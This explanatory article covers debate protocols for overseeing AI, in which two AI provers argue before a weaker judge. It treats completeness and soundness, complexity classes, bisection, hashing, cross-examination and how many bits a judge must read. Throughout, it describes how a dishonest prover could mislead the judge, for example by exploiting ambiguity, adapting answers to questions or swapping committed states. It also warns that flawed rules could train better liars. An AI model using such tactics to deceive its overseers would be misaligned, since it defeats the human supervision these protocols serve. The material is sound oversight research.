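# Debate protocols for overseeing AI: transcript length, output encoding and whether the provers converge

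## How two AI provers argue before a judge

A debate protocol sets the rules for two capable AI systems, called provers or debaters, to argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. The judge, or verifier, can be a person or a simple algorithm, and gives a verdict after checking a small part of the argument. Where a protocol gives the provers different roles, researchers call them Alice and Bob. The transcript is everything the provers write, including the parts the judge never reads.

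Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Developers train language models partly by rating their outputs and reinforcing those the raters approve. When the work becomes too long or too difficult for the raters to judge, their ratings start to reward outputs that merely look right. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), counts debate among the most promising candidate solutions but adds that every protocol so far is insufficient in some way.

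*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it through that input. The reviewer then disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library, saying the library does not behave that way. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

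### The 2018 proposal

Complexity theorists had studied competing provers since at least the 1990s. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned the idea into a way of training AI systems. Their game has five steps:

1. Both provers see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
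5. Each prover's reward depends on winning, and one prover's gain is the other's loss.

The last step makes the game zero-sum, which means the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as when two people bet £10 and the loser pays the winner. In the 2018 version, the provers choose their own answers and may agree. Later formal versions usually fix the sides. Alice says yes or no, and Bob argues the opposite. The judge's rules then produce a score between −1 and 1. Alice receives that score, and Bob receives its negative.

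Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bob's first reply would have been enough to defeat her original answer.

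The exchange stays short because it follows a single line of argument. If every statement allowed ten possible replies, six statements would follow one path out of a million. The full reason for the right answer may depend on all million paths, but strong opponents have an incentive to steer toward the other side's weakest point. Similarly, an amateur who cannot tell which opening move in Go is best can still count the score after two experts finish the game.

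All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that honesty wins in equilibrium, where neither prover could gain by changing only its own strategy.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one machine experiment, which used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Two provers saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. Each prover named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, but the honest prover won 88.9% of the time when the provers chose the six pixels. Much of that gain came from a rule that made the dishonest prover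 commit to a false digit at the start. Without it, the honest prover won 74.4% of the time. The provers chose their moves by search, with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested the game under strong play but not whether training would produce such play.

Later experiments moved to language and human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for people but mixed results for weaker AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and answers the judge's questions. The studies reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that judges do worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant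 has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### What a protocol has to guarantee

Theorists require a debate protocol to have completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a prover with a correct claim can win. For example, a programmer whose code has no bug can beat any reviewer. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim will lose to an honest opponent. If the code has a bug, the reviewer can win however the programmer defends it.

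*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states both as probabilities. If Alice's claim is true and she follows the protocol, the judge must accept it with probability at least *c*, which is above one half. If it is false and Bob follows the protocol, the judge must accept it with probability at most *s*, which is below one half. Both bounds must hold against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing time. When nothing in the computation is random, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0. With *c* at 2/3 and *s* at 1/3, the judge may err in one debate out of three, but the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right more than 99.9% of the time.

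Many tasks have no mathematical definition of a good result, so the theory also needs a stand-in for a person's opinion. It uses a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to questions such as "Is this clause of the contract ambiguous?" Both the provers and the judge can consult it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain that in practice a prover does this by predicting what a person would say, using what it has learned in training, while the judge needs an actual person to answer. The human labour required therefore depends only on the judge's questions.

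The black box also helps explain why there are two provers. Some of the best-known theorems of complexity theory show how a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover, but they assume a computation with a precise mathematical description and can fail when some of its steps are calls to a black box. A second, competing prover avoids this problem because it has a reason to look for any incorrect step, so the judge doesn't have to.

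Guarantees also differ in how much the honest prover must know about its opponent. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is dominant. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, and the other sees the commitment and makes the best reply. If one player in rock-paper-scissors has to reveal a hand first, the second player can always win, although no single hand is best whatever the opponent plays.

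In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to debate. If honest play is dominant, Bob can follow one fixed procedure against any strategy Alice uses. If the protocol offers only a Stackelberg guarantee, Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but the reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues consider honest play much easier to train for when it is dominant. Neither guarantee ensures that training will find the winning strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to most of the earlier theory.

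### How hard the questions can be

Complexity theory sorts questions by how fast the computation needed to answer them grows with *n*, the length of the question. Growth can be polynomial, like *n*² or *n*³, or exponential, like 2ⁿ. For *n* = 50, *n*³ is 125,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵. A computer that performs a billion steps a second takes about a tenth of a millisecond to perform *n*³ steps and 13 days to perform 2ⁿ. Doubling *n* to 100 multiplies *n*³ by eight but raises 2ⁿ to about 10³⁰, which would take the same computer about forty trillion years.

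Six classes of yes-or-no questions recur in the theory of debate:

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Questions where a "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does this network contain 300 people who are all friends with one another? |
| PSPACE | Questions an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in Go with a limit on turns? |
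| EXP | Questions an algorithm can answer in exponential time | Does this program stop within 2ⁿ steps? |
| NEXP | Questions where a "yes" has evidence, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Can three colours cover a network of 2ⁿ points, given by a short formula, so that no neighbours match? |
| EXPSPACE | Questions an algorithm can answer with an exponential amount of memory | Does this program ever answer yes, if it may use 2ⁿ cells of memory? |

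Each class contains all the ones above it. EXP is known to be larger than P, NEXP larger than NP, and EXPSPACE larger than PSPACE. Whether P and NP differ is an open problem, though most experts expect that they do. The example of the 300 friends, from Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, shows why. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every set of 300.

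Complexity classes correspond to the stages of a debate. A judge working alone in polynomial time can answer the questions in P. If one prover first offers evidence, the judge can answer those in NP. If an opponent may then reply, the judge can answer questions of the form "is there a statement by Alice that survives every reply by Bob?" Each further turn adds another "is there" or "for every" to the question. Irving and colleagues showed that, with a polynomial number of turns and perfect play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE.

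They call these arguments only analogies, since they do not expect any practical AI to solve all of PSPACE. The result means that, in principle, a judge's limited computing power need not restrict training to questions the judge could answer alone. Lechner and colleagues doubt that computing power is the right thing to compare. They argue that an AI's advantage over people probably comes more from facts it has learned about the world than from an ability to solve the worst cases of hard mathematical problems.

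### Four quantities in one example

Suppose Alice runs a computation of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps and announces the result. Each step combines two earlier bits into a new one by a fixed rule, as a logic gate does. At step 700,000, the rule gives 0 but Alice writes 1. She carries out the other 1,048,575 steps correctly, but her final answer can still be wrong because later steps may depend on the wrong bit.

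The simplest way to debate this is step-pointing: Alice writes out every step, Bob names one as wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Bob has to name step 700,000 itself. If he picks a later step that inherited the wrong value, the judge will find that it follows from its inputs, and Alice will win. If Alice made no mistake anywhere, Bob has nothing to point to. "How long is the debate?" now has four possible answers:

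| Quantity | In the example, with step-pointing |
|---|---|
| Length of the disputed computation | 1,048,576 steps |
| Length of the transcript | 1,048,576 bits from Alice, plus a 20-bit step number from Bob |
| Work of each prover | About a million steps for Alice to run the computation, and about as many for Bob to rerun it and find where her record goes wrong |
| Amount the judge reads | 23 bits |

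The last figure follows from a bound in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The judge reads Bob's 20-bit step number, which identifies one of 2²⁰ steps, then the bit Alice wrote for that step and the step's two input bits.

These quantities can change independently. In bisection, the provers repeatedly halve the disputed stretch until they disagree about a single step. This cuts the exchange to about 20 rounds, but an honest prover still has to compute a million steps. For a computation of 2⁵⁰ steps, step-pointing would need a transcript of about 10¹⁵ bits, of which the judge would read 53. The provers would have to do about a billion times as much computing as in the million-step case. The 2018 theory does not count this computing because it gives both provers unlimited power. The 2023 protocols count it separately from the judge's time, and later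 work deals with cases in which an honest Bob cannot find the error.

The word "query" also needs care, because some papers use it for a bit that the judge reads and others for a question that the judge puts to the human-judgement oracle. In the example, the judge reads 23 bits and asks the oracle nothing, because a fixed rule settles every step. If step 700,000 had recorded a person's opinion on whether a contract clause was ambiguous, the judge would also have had to ask the oracle.

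## Polynomially and exponentially long exchanges

The difficulty of the questions a debate can settle depends on how long the provers may argue, what they may ask in private, and whether the judge can look up parts of a text too long to read in full. Theorists usually give both provers unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob finds an error whenever there is one. The judge is limited to polynomial time.

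### Two ways to settle the million-step dispute

In the example of 1,048,576 steps, suppose Alice's mistake at step 700,000 carries through to her final answer. Under step-pointing, Bob answers "700,000" and the judge checks that entry in her record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out exact rules for this in their 2023 paper. Bob must also list the earlier entries that the step depends on, so the judge knows where to look. They call the method cross-examination, a term other researchers use for a different protocol.

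Bisection avoids writing out the full record by using states. The state after a step is everything that later steps may still use. If each step can use only the last 1,000 bits written, a state is 1,000 bits long. Alice first announces the final state. In each round she gives the state halfway through the disputed stretch, and Bob says which half is wrong.

| Round | Alice gives the state after step | Half that Bob disputes | Steps still in dispute |
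|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | second | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | first | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | second | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | first | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 699,998 | second | 2 |
| 20 | 699,999 | second | 1 |

After 20 halvings, only step 700,000 is left. The provers agree on the state just before it, so the judge applies the rule to two bits, gets 0 and rejects Alice's 1. Alice has given 20 midpoints, or 20,000 bits, about a fiftieth of the full record.

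If Alice's final answer is wrong, Bob always has a half to dispute, because if both halves were right, the whole stretch would be right too. Alice can depart from her own record, but that can only move the error, not remove it. In round 2, for instance, she could give the true state after step 786,432, which would make everything up to that point correct. But a correct run from there leads to the right final answer, and Alice has announced a wrong one, so Bob disputes the second half. If her answer is right, she gives the true state every time, and Bob loses whichever half he picks.

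### Keeping the states short

Bisection saves space only if the states are short. If any step may use any earlier bit, the state after step 524,288 is 524,288 bits long, and Alice's 20 midpoints total almost 14 million bits, about 13 times as many as step-pointing would need.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, solved this problem for a client with a weak computer who rents several servers to do the same job. Their protocol finds the right answer as long as one server is honest. If two servers return different results, the client uses bisection to find a step on which they differ. The servers send a hash of each state instead of the state itself. A hash is a string of perhaps 256 bits that a fixed function computes from the data. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so a server can't swap in another state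 after sending a hash. As *Specular* (2022) explains, the client then asks for the last state on which both servers agreed, checks it against the hash and runs the disputed step itself.

Even one full state may be too large for the client, and the usual remedy is a Merkle tree. A server cuts the state into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. A state of about a million bits makes 4,096 blocks of 256 bits. To prove what one block contains, the server reveals 3,328 bits, consisting of the block and the 12 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the client recomputes the root.

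The client can also update the root when a step changes a block, because only the hashes on that path change. In the procedure from *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the server supplies a log of every memory location the step reads or writes, and the client derives the new root from the old root and the log without seeing the rest of the state. In the million-step example, the 20 midpoints shrink to 5,120 bits. Checking the last step, which reads two bits and writes one, takes about 10,000 more bits.

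The servers can also finish in fewer rounds by sending more hashes in each. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), the party defending the result sends the roots for several evenly spaced states at once. If each round cuts the disputed stretch into 32 parts, four rounds are enough for a million steps.

These methods work in practice. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers. *Verde* (2025) extends refereed delegation to machine learning, including model training. Its designers had to write a software library to make the calculations exactly repeatable. Otherwise two honest servers could get slightly different numbers from the same job, and the client would search for a cheater when neither had cheated.

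However, a prover with unlimited computing power could find two states with the same hash and switch between them. The theory of debate assumes provers this powerful, so it needs other ways to hold Alice to a long text.

Randomness causes a separate problem, which Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. Suppose each step of a simulation includes a coin toss, and Alice reports a thousand heads in a row. Each toss is possible, so Bob can't point to a false step, although the whole run is almost impossible. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the computation repeatable, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real AI systems could learn to play that version. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues stops Alice from choosing the outcomes of random steps. She states a probability for each one, both provers supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum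 decides the outcome. As long as one prover chooses at random, the other can't steer the result.

### Polynomially many turns

A debate with a fixed number of turns can answer the questions in one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit of 100 gates can do the same job as a given circuit of 500. She shows the smaller circuit, and Bob looks for an input on which the two differ. The judge runs both circuits on that input. The question "is there a circuit of 100 gates such that, for every input, the outputs match?" belongs to the second level because it has one "is there" followed by one "for every".

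In bisection, more rounds let the provers settle longer computations. If Alice gives enough midpoints in each turn to cut the remaining stretch into 1,000 parts, three rounds can settle a billion steps and ten rounds can settle 10³⁰. With polynomially many midpoints per turn, any fixed number of rounds covers only polynomially many steps, but a polynomial number of rounds can settle an exponentially long computation.

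This matters for PSPACE because a machine with little memory can run for a very long time. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and could pass through all of them before stopping. If it repeated a state, it would loop forever, so a computation that stops takes at most 2³⁰⁰ steps, and 300 halvings reduce it to one. Each midpoint takes 300 bits, so Alice writes only 90,000 bits in the whole debate. In general, a debate about a machine with *S* bits of memory takes about *S* rounds and *S*² bits.

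Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting primes. Suppose Alice has to say how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. She gives a total and the number below 2⁹⁹. If her total is wrong, she must have miscounted in one of the two halves, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and after 100 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes directly would take about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, steps.

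Debate with polynomially many turns answers exactly the questions in PSPACE if the judge reads everything and the provers see each other's messages. *Writeup* (2020), a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI, explains in a footnote why such debates can't go beyond PSPACE. An algorithm can work out who would win under perfect play by trying every possible debate in turn. There may be exponentially many, but the algorithm needs to store only the current one, backing up a turn at a time to try alternatives. If each debate has polynomial length, polynomial memory is enough.

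Irving and colleagues add that the judge doesn't need to keep the whole debate in mind. A person who could follow only three statements at a time could still check each round of a bisection against the one before it. They suspect that real people would judge less well that way, but only experiments can settle the question.

### Exponentially long transcripts

Alice can now write an exponentially long text, and the judge can look up any position in it. The judge still reads only a polynomial number of bits, but can go straight to entry 700,000 without reading the entries before it.

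Suppose the debate is about whether a network of 2⁵⁰ points can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A short formula tells the judge whether any two points are neighbours. Alice writes a table giving the colour of every point, which has about 10¹⁵ entries. Bob then names two neighbours with the same colour, if there are any. His message takes 100 bits, 50 for each point, and the judge checks it by applying the formula and looking up two entries in the table.

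One exponentially long table followed by one short pointer can settle every question in NEXP, because a "yes" to such a question has evidence of at most exponential length. Alice writes down the evidence and every step of checking it, and Bob points to a step that fails. The format cannot settle questions outside NEXP, because if Alice's claim is true, her table is evidence for it, and an algorithm could check the table against every possible pointer in exponential time.

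Alice has to finish the table before Bob picks two points to compare. Otherwise she could choose the colours to suit his question, calling point 17 red when he compares it with point 42 and blue when he compares it with point 99.

If Bob too can write at length, and the provers can alternate exponentially many times, debate reaches EXPSPACE. This is derived here from the theorem that alternating exponential time equals exponential space, and is not a result from the papers on debate. Bisection shows why. A machine with 2ⁿ bits of memory has 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible states, which is also the most steps it can take before stopping, so 2ⁿ halvings are enough to reach a single step. In each round Alice writes the states at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch of the computation, each 2ⁿ bits long, and Bob chooses a half. The transcript has about 3 × 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ bits, which is exponential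 in *n*.

A polynomial-time judge can't read even one of these states, so Bob ends by pointing to an error of Alice's, either a bit she copied wrongly from one round to the next or a bit that doesn't follow in the final step. The judge looks up that bit and the few others that determine it. EXPSPACE is also the upper limit for this format, because an algorithm with exponential memory can hold the longest possible transcript and so can try every debate in turn.

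Nobody could run such a debate on a large question. For *n* = 50, Alice would write around 4 × 10³⁰ bits.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues found a way to commit Alice to a table without her writing it out. In their version of cross-examination, Bob can question copies of Alice as she was at an earlier point in the debate. The copies can't communicate, and none knows what has happened since or what Bob has asked the others.

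In the colouring example, Alice only claims that a colouring exists. Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of point 17 and another for the colour of point 42. The first copy doesn't know which other point Bob is asking about, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. If it always says "red", then red is in effect Alice's fixed colour for point 17. The same is true of every other point, so her answers form a table of 2⁵⁰ colours that nobody has written down. Bob, who has unlimited computing power, works out what the table contains, finds two neighbours with the same colour, and shows the judge those two answers.

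Alice could try to avoid having a table by answering at random. Bob would then ask several copies the same question and quote two contradictory answers. If each copy tossed a coin between red and blue, ten copies would all agree with probability 1/512. An honest Alice's copies also need a rule for choosing the same colouring, because most networks that can be coloured have many valid colourings, and swapping two colours always gives another. They could all take the first in alphabetical order.

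Cross-examination thus extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP with a short transcript. It also makes bisection work when states are too long to write and Alice can't use hashes. She describes each midpoint only vaguely, but Bob can ask her copies for any bit of it, so he can choose a half as if she had written out every state. When the dispute comes down to one step, Alice has to give the judge the few bits involved. Either they match her copies' answers and the step is wrong, or they don't and Bob can show the judge a copy's conflicting answer.

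A prover is easy to copy when it is a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can run the same model again with the later messages removed.

The idea came from debates between people, in which the dishonest side kept winning through ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues asked debaters to argue about puzzles from a physics book, including one about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. One dishonest argument was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice with its bubble. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and bubble together displaced more, and they don't. The dishonest debater chose whichever meaning made the part of the argument under attack true.

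With cross-examination, the honest debater first asks a copy of the other debater which meaning it intends, then attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. Suppose, for example, that a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, it contains only one. Asking a copy to define the range commits the debater to one of these two errors.

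Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, though they hadn't measured its effect. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Their earlier free-form debates hadn't worked reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour. People can't copy themselves, so the team devised substitutes. In one, the debaters go back to an earlier round whenever someone gives a surprising answer. In another, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers without having heard the rest of the debate.

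Cross-examination may also be harder to train for. A prover has to agree with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, and in self-play the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates have no secret way to coordinate, and they lose if they choose different moves. Barnes and colleagues believe this kind of game has no equilibrium.

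### Private messages

Complexity theorists had earlier studied refereed games, which are debates in which the judge talks to each prover privately. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that one round of private questions and answers is enough to decide any problem in PSPACE, and that polynomially many rounds decide exactly the problems in EXP, as Kol and Raz recount in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014). One public round, in which Alice makes a statement and Bob replies, reaches only the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

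When both provers see every message, each can fit its next message to what the other has said, and an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out the result by trying every possible sequence of messages. If the judge instead asks Alice and Bob privately about different parts of a computation, neither knows what the other was asked. Each may then do best by choosing at random among several replies, as a poker player sometimes bluffs. The algorithm can no longer settle each position separately, because a good reply in one depends on what the prover would do in others that look the same to it. An algorithm with exponential time can write out the whole game and calculate the best probabilities, so debates with private messages can decide only problems in EXP.

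The judge must also keep its random choices hidden. According to *Class Description*, an entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes, refereed games can decide only problems in PSPACE if the provers can see the judge's coin tosses.

Cross-examination reaches NEXP, which contains EXP, because each question goes to a fresh copy of the prover that has no memory of the judge's earlier questions. The copies' answers therefore have to come from a fixed table, whereas a prover in a refereed game remembers the earlier questions and can adapt its later answers to them.

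Kol and Raz also calculated how much extra rounds shorten the messages. They consider a circuit whose longest chain of gates, each feeding the next, has length *d*. With *r* rounds, the parties exchange about *d* to the power 1/*r* bits, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the circuit. For a chain of 1,024 gates, *d* to the power 1/*r* is 1,024 with one round, 32 with two and 4 with five. However, their judge needs a special encoding of the input.

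### Why the provers have to compete

A single prover can also convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a question in PSPACE. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof of this result, known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. The result seems to make the second prover unnecessary.

The proof turns logic into algebra. It replaces "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These expressions give the same results as the logic when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, but the judge can also calculate them for other numbers. For example, if *x* is 17 and *y* is 5, then *xy* is 85, even though 85 is not a truth value. The prover makes claims about the formula as a whole, and the judge tests them at random points. Two different formulas in one variable whose highest power is 100 can agree at no more than 100 points. If the judge picks at random from a million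 points, a false claim has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a test.

The algebraic method breaks down when a step of the computation requires a person's judgement. For example, the human-judgement oracle can tell the judge whether clause 6 of a contract is ambiguous, and the computation represents 6 as the bits 110. The method would require querying the oracle about a clause whose first bit is 17, which does not exist.

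No cleverer method can fix this in general either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work from 1994 showing that IP = PSPACE is false when computations can query a black-box oracle. Suppose Alice claims that people would find none of 2⁵⁰ possible clauses ambiguous, when in fact they would find exactly one ambiguous, and she won't reveal which. The question is in PSPACE, because an algorithm could check the clauses one at a time and store only a counter. But a judge who asked the oracle about a billion randomly chosen clauses would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the ambiguous one. If there is a second prover, Bob, he can name the clause, and the judge can check it with one query.

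Bisection works with a black box because the judge never has to analyse the computation as a whole. If the last disputed step is a query to the oracle, the judge makes the same query. Step-pointing and cross-examination work for the same reason.

The result for private messages is less certain to hold when the computation includes a black box, such as human judgement. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* attributes the proof that refereed games reach EXP to the same kind of algebra used to prove IP = PSPACE. The catalogue entry notes that the upper limit of EXP holds with any black box, but gives the equality only for computations without one. A designer who wants human judgement inside the computation therefore can't rely on the equality, and has more reason to use cross-examination.

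### The assumption of perfect play

These results assume that the provers play perfectly. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) applies the same standard to other ways of training AI systems. A proposal reaches a complexity class if a polynomial-time judge has some strategy under which any model that plays perfectly answers every question in the class correctly.

| Proposal | Class |
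|---|---|
| Imitation learning: an AI copies what a person would do | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification: an AI imitates a person who can consult copies of that AI | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modelling: AI assistants help a person rate the next AI | PSPACE |
| Market making: one AI predicts the judge's final opinion while another looks for arguments that would change it | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
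| Amplification or market making with pointers to texts of any length | R, the questions an algorithm can settle in any finite time |

Hubinger proved only that each proposal reaches at least the class shown, and a follow-up post soon raised amplification to EXP. The ranking also depends on details of the rules. For example, amplification moves from PSPACE to R when a person can pass a pointer to a long document instead of the document itself.

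One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that such results can't show that a trained system is safe. Perfect play in these games would solve problems outside P, assuming that PSPACE is larger than P, and the commenter claimed that no physical machine can do that. A safety argument that covers only perfect play would therefore not apply to any system that someone could build.

Another commenter objected that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size and don't limit what a machine can do at a given size. A person can solve a small logic puzzle from a class that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. The same commenter accepted that real models won't play perfectly, but thought it was still useful to know what perfect play would produce. Engineers similarly trust a learning method more if someone has proved that it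 would find the best strategy given unlimited data and computing power.

The reply succeeds as a defence of the theorems, which show what a protocol could reward. If the best strategy under a set of rules is to lie, better training will tend to produce better liars, and a designer can reject those rules without running an experiment. The step-by-step arguments also apply to small cases. Two ordinary computers can bisect a million-step computation today without anyone first having to solve all of PSPACE.

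The objection still applies to any claim that trained provers will be honest. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will reach optimal play, so the behavior of near-optimal provers matters. They hope such provers would sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument". A slightly suboptimal prover may fail to find the one wrong step in a million, and the honest side then loses in both bisection and step-pointing.

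## How much of the transcript the judge must read

In step-pointing, Alice writes more than a million bits and the judge reads 23. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues generalize the number of bits read into a measure called debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict, however long the transcript is.

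Debate query complexity is defined for any function *f* that turns an input of *n* bits into a 0 or a 1, such as parity, which is 1 when the input contains an odd number of ones. One prover argues that the answer is 0 and the other that it is 1. They take turns writing single bits for a number of rounds fixed in advance. The judge then reads bits from the input or the transcript in any order, choosing each position based on the bits already read. The protocol works if the prover with the correct answer can always force the right verdict. The debate query complexity of *f* is the smallest ℓ for which some working protocol has a judge who never reads more than ℓ bits.

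The count includes every bit the judge reads from the input or the transcript, but not the judge's computing time. No function requires more than *n* bits, because the judge could read all *n* bits of the input and work out the answer alone. Debate is useful when it lets the judge read far fewer than *n* bits.

### Two ways to check a circuit

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

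One way to debate a circuit's output is to trace it back gate by gate. Suppose Alice says the output is 0, Bob says it is 1, and the last gate is an AND, which gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If Alice is right, at least one input is 0, and she points to it. Say that input comes from an OR gate, which gives 0 only if both its inputs are 0. If Bob is right that this gate gives 1, at least one of its inputs is 1, and he points to that. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge reads that bit and accepts its value as the circuit's output.

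A prover who is right about the output can stay right at every gate down to the inputs. If an AND gate gives 1, both its inputs are 1, so Alice's choice can't hurt Bob. If an OR gate gives 0, both its inputs are 0, so Bob's choice can't hurt Alice. In the circuit (*a* OR *b*) AND (*c* OR *d*), suppose *b* is 1 and the other three inputs are 0. The output is 0, so Alice points to the second OR gate. Bob must then choose *c* or *d*, and the judge finds a 0 either way.

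The judge reads one bit for each gate on the path and one bit of input, for a total of depth plus 1 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this walk from a game by Karchmer and Wigderson, in which the function gives 0 on one player's input and 1 on the other's, and the two players cooperate to find a position where the inputs differ. The number of bits they need to exchange equals the depth of the shallowest AND/OR circuit for the function.

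The walk is short for shallow circuits. A balanced tree of about a million gates has depth 20, so the judge reads 21 bits. But if the gates form a chain, each taking the previous gate's output as input, the depth is about a million and the judge reads about a million bits.

With step-pointing, the number of bits the judge must read depends on the circuit's size, not its depth. It is at most log₂(size) + 3, which for a circuit of 2²⁰ gates is 23 bits: 20 for Bob's pointer and three for the values of the gate and its two inputs. The judge reads the pointer first, although Bob writes it last, and can find the two inputs without reading anything else because the judge knows the circuit's layout. The 23 bits are enough whether the circuit is a tree or a chain, and doubling the number of gates adds only one bit.

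The protocol must also let Bob point to the output gate, and he wins if the judge finds a 1 there. Without this rule, Alice, who is arguing for 0, could write a correct record that ends in 1, and Bob would have no wrong gate to name.

### Removing rounds the judge never reads

A limit on reading also limits how long a transcript can usefully be. A judge who reads three bits always starts at the same position, because the judge has seen nothing yet. The second position depends on whether the first bit was 0 or 1, so it has two possibilities, and the third has four. Across all possible debates, the judge can therefore reach at most seven positions. In general, a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions in the input and transcript together. For 23 bits, that is 8,388,607.

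No verdict can depend on the rest of the transcript, but deleting it could still change what the provers write. For example, Bob's bit in round 9 may be a reply to what Alice wrote in round 8, even if the judge can never read her message.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by having the honest prover imagine the missing round. When round 8 is dropped, an honest Alice works out what she would have written in it, pretends that Bob replied with a 0, and continues with her original strategy. That strategy beat every possible Bob, including one who wrote 0 in round 8, so it still wins. An honest Bob likewise pretends that Alice wrote a 0. The provers can therefore drop every round in which neither bit is one the judge could ever read, which leaves fewer than 2^ℓ rounds.

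If the judge reads at most *a* × log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the input length in bits and *a* is a constant, the debate needs fewer than *n*^*a* rounds. The transcript therefore never needs to be more than polynomially long. For example, with a 1,000-bit input and a limit of 20 bits read, rounds beyond about the first million are useless.

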